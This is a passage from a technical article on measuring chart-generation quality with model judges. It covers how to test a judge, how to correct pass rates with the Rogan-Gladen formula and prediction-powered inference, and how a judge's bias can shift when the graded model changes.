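UniChart did no better on the harder, human-written questions with the original charts than with Llama's. A question that the model can't answer from a perfect chart can't be used to detect a faulty one. *CharTide*, which uses questions about charts as a training reward, avoids this problem by discarding charts whose questions its question-answering model can't answer from the original.

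Ford and colleagues reviewed 166 questions that UniChart got wrong only on GPT-3.5's charts. In 38 cases (23%), the error was UniChart's. Most of the rest came from overlapping labels (55) or badly formatted dates (49), such as "2024.00". But two people who rated 100 charts from each model on how well they served their purpose gave Llama's charts 3.87 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's 3.85, despite the 14-point gap in the table. An odd date format may cause an answer to fail a strict comparison without bothering a human reader much.

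The other weakness is that questions may cover only part of a chart. If three questions each ask about one bar in a chart of twelve, they will miss a single wrong bar at least three-quarters of the time. Code that can read the plotted data would compare all twelve bars, so questions are most useful when the grader has only a picture, or when the goal is to learn whether someone can read the chart.

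### Testing a judge before relying on it

All these designs depend on a model for part of the verdict, and published accuracy figures were measured on other charts, with other prompts and often with older models. A developer should therefore start by testing the judge on a labelled sample from the real task, with outputs from every system the judge will grade.

*Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of image generators, shows why it is worth testing a judge before using it. Experts labelled 2,400 outputs from nine generators, and the researchers ran four candidate judges on the same outputs. Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.72 for InternVL3-8B, 0.62 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1, the only one trained specifically to judge.

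The sample should test the verdict the developer will use. *KnowVis* (2026), which checks generated images against lists of questions, compared its judge with people on 480 images, both for single questions and for the final pass or fail. Five annotators also independently labelled 288 of the questions to measure how much people agreed with each other. Labellers should not know the judge's verdict, and the final measurement should exclude charts used to improve the prompt.

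Further tests need few or no extra labels:

| Test | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 30 or more good charts for each fault that matters, with that fault added, plus harmless changes | Errors missed, by fault; harmless changes that alter the verdict |
| Swapped order | Every pair in both orders, including some equally good pairs | Verdicts that change |
| Reworded prompt | Two wordings with the same meaning, each run twice | Agreement between wordings, and of each wording with itself |
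| Repeat runs | The same charts several times, in the software that will do the grading | Verdicts that change, especially near the pass mark |

A judge that catches all 30 examples of a fault could still miss nearly 10% of such cases in the long run. Natural faults are also likely to be harder to spot than planted ones, so these tests are better at ruling out a bad judge than at proving that a judge is good. A judge can pass the last three tests by giving every chart the same score, so those tests can't replace the labelled sample.

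### Correcting a pass rate

The labelled sample gives the judge's recall and specificity, and a developer can use these to correct the pass rate it reports (the observed rate). An earlier equation predicted the reported rate from the true one. Solving it for the true rate, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

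true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Gemini-3-Pro had a recall of 93.6% and a specificity of 57.9% on copied charts. If it passes 52.4% of a system's charts, the share that should pass is (0.524 + 0.579 − 1)/(0.936 + 0.579 − 1) = 0.103/0.515, or 20%.

The result looks more exact than it is, because the recall and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate θ:

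[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n charts, r is the recall measured on m₁ correct charts, and s is the specificity measured on m₀ faulty ones. If the developer has labels for 50 correct charts and 50 faulty ones, and so many unlabelled charts that the first term is negligible, the standard error is 10.9 points and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 41%.

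Much of the margin of error comes from dividing by r + s − 1, which is 0.515 here and so nearly doubles every error. Labelling more faulty charts helps a little. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests about 70 faulty charts and 30 correct ones, which narrows the margin from 21 points to 18. Even with all 315 labels from the *ChartJudgeBench* copies, the margin would be 12 points.

The developer could also ignore the judge and rely on human labels alone. If people label 100 randomly chosen charts and find 20 correct, the margin of error is only about 8 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the corrected judge's recall and specificity are equal, it is more precise than this only when both are above 85% and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven text judges they tested on *Chatbot Arena* comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier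 benchmark.

### Adding a few human labels to many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a pass rate, the estimate is

λ × judge's pass rate on unlabelled charts + average of (human label − λ × judge's verdict) on labelled charts

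where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. With λ = 1, this is the judge's pass rate minus the amount by which the judge overstates the pass rate on the labelled charts. If the judge passes 52.4% of several thousand charts, and on 100 labelled ones it passes 54 where people pass 20, the estimate is 52.4 − 34, or 18.4%.

The number λ sets the judge's weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement, picks λ automatically based on how good the predictions are, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

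The next table shows the formulas' results for a true rate of 20%, with 100 human labels and unlimited judge scores. The second judge is hypothetical.

| Method | Margin, Gemini-3-Pro on copies | Margin, judge with 95% recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate, 50 correct and 50 faulty | ±21 points | ±5.5 points |
| 100 random labels, no judge | ±7.8 points | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±9.7 points | ±4.3 points |
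| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±7.1 points | ±4.1 points |

With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, the best λ is about 0.33, and all its scores are worth only about 20 extra human labels. The better judge's scores would be worth more than 270 labels. A judge that seems useful for grading may therefore save very little labelling when someone needs an accurate pass rate.

Published examples of using the method with chart judges are hard to find, but it isn't limited to text, and the original paper's examples include astronomy and remote sensing. The main requirement is that the labelled charts be a random sample of the ones being graded. Picking only charts that look suspicious would bias the estimate unless the developer corrected for how they were chosen.

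### When the graded model changes

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the pass-rate correction lets a developer measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that this was not true of judges of programming agents, and a study of image generators shows how the same problem can arise with pictures.

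*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting a correct picture for a prompt such as one object to the left of another. The first took a single image from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. In the second, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the same generator before that training. People and two automatic judges graded both results for 398 prompts. One judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions about each image. The other used models to find the objects and their colours, then applied fixed rules.

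| Grader | Best of 16 | Trained generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |
| Object detection and rules | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |
| Both must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 points |

Qwen accepted 95% of the correct images from each source, but it accepted 34.7% of the faulty images from best-of-16 and only 18.8% of those from the trained generator. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a similar model had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the faults that remained were the ones such models overlook. The same could happen in any chart system that uses a judge to choose among drafts.

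The rule-based judge had the opposite bias. It accepted 90% of the trained generator's correct images but 79% of the correct best-of-16 images, probably in part because the generator had been trained on a similar detector. Requiring an image to pass both judges did not cancel out the two biases.

Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates on the trained generator's images would not have fixed the ranking either. Best-of-16 would still wrongly come out ahead, at 76.5% to the trained generator's 75.9%. Correcting each score with the error rates for its own source recovers the human figures.

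The damage can be much worse when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used text judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. *PPI++*, using labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

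Fiedler recommends publishing recall + specificity − 1 for each graded model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. A small difference does not prove that using a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference could have been zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

Developers often have to assume that a judge's error rates, measured on labelled examples, also hold for other kinds of examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses such rates to correct the verdicts of a text judge that decides whether two reviews of a paper raise the same point. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper calls applying the rates to such pairs "plausible but untested".

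The only dependable protection is to label a fresh sample whenever the graded model changes, and a small sample may not be enough. With 25 faulty outputs from each system, a developer usually could not distinguish even a gap as large as Bhatnagar's, 34.7% against 18.8% false acceptance, from chance. With 100 from each, the developer would still miss it about a quarter of the time.
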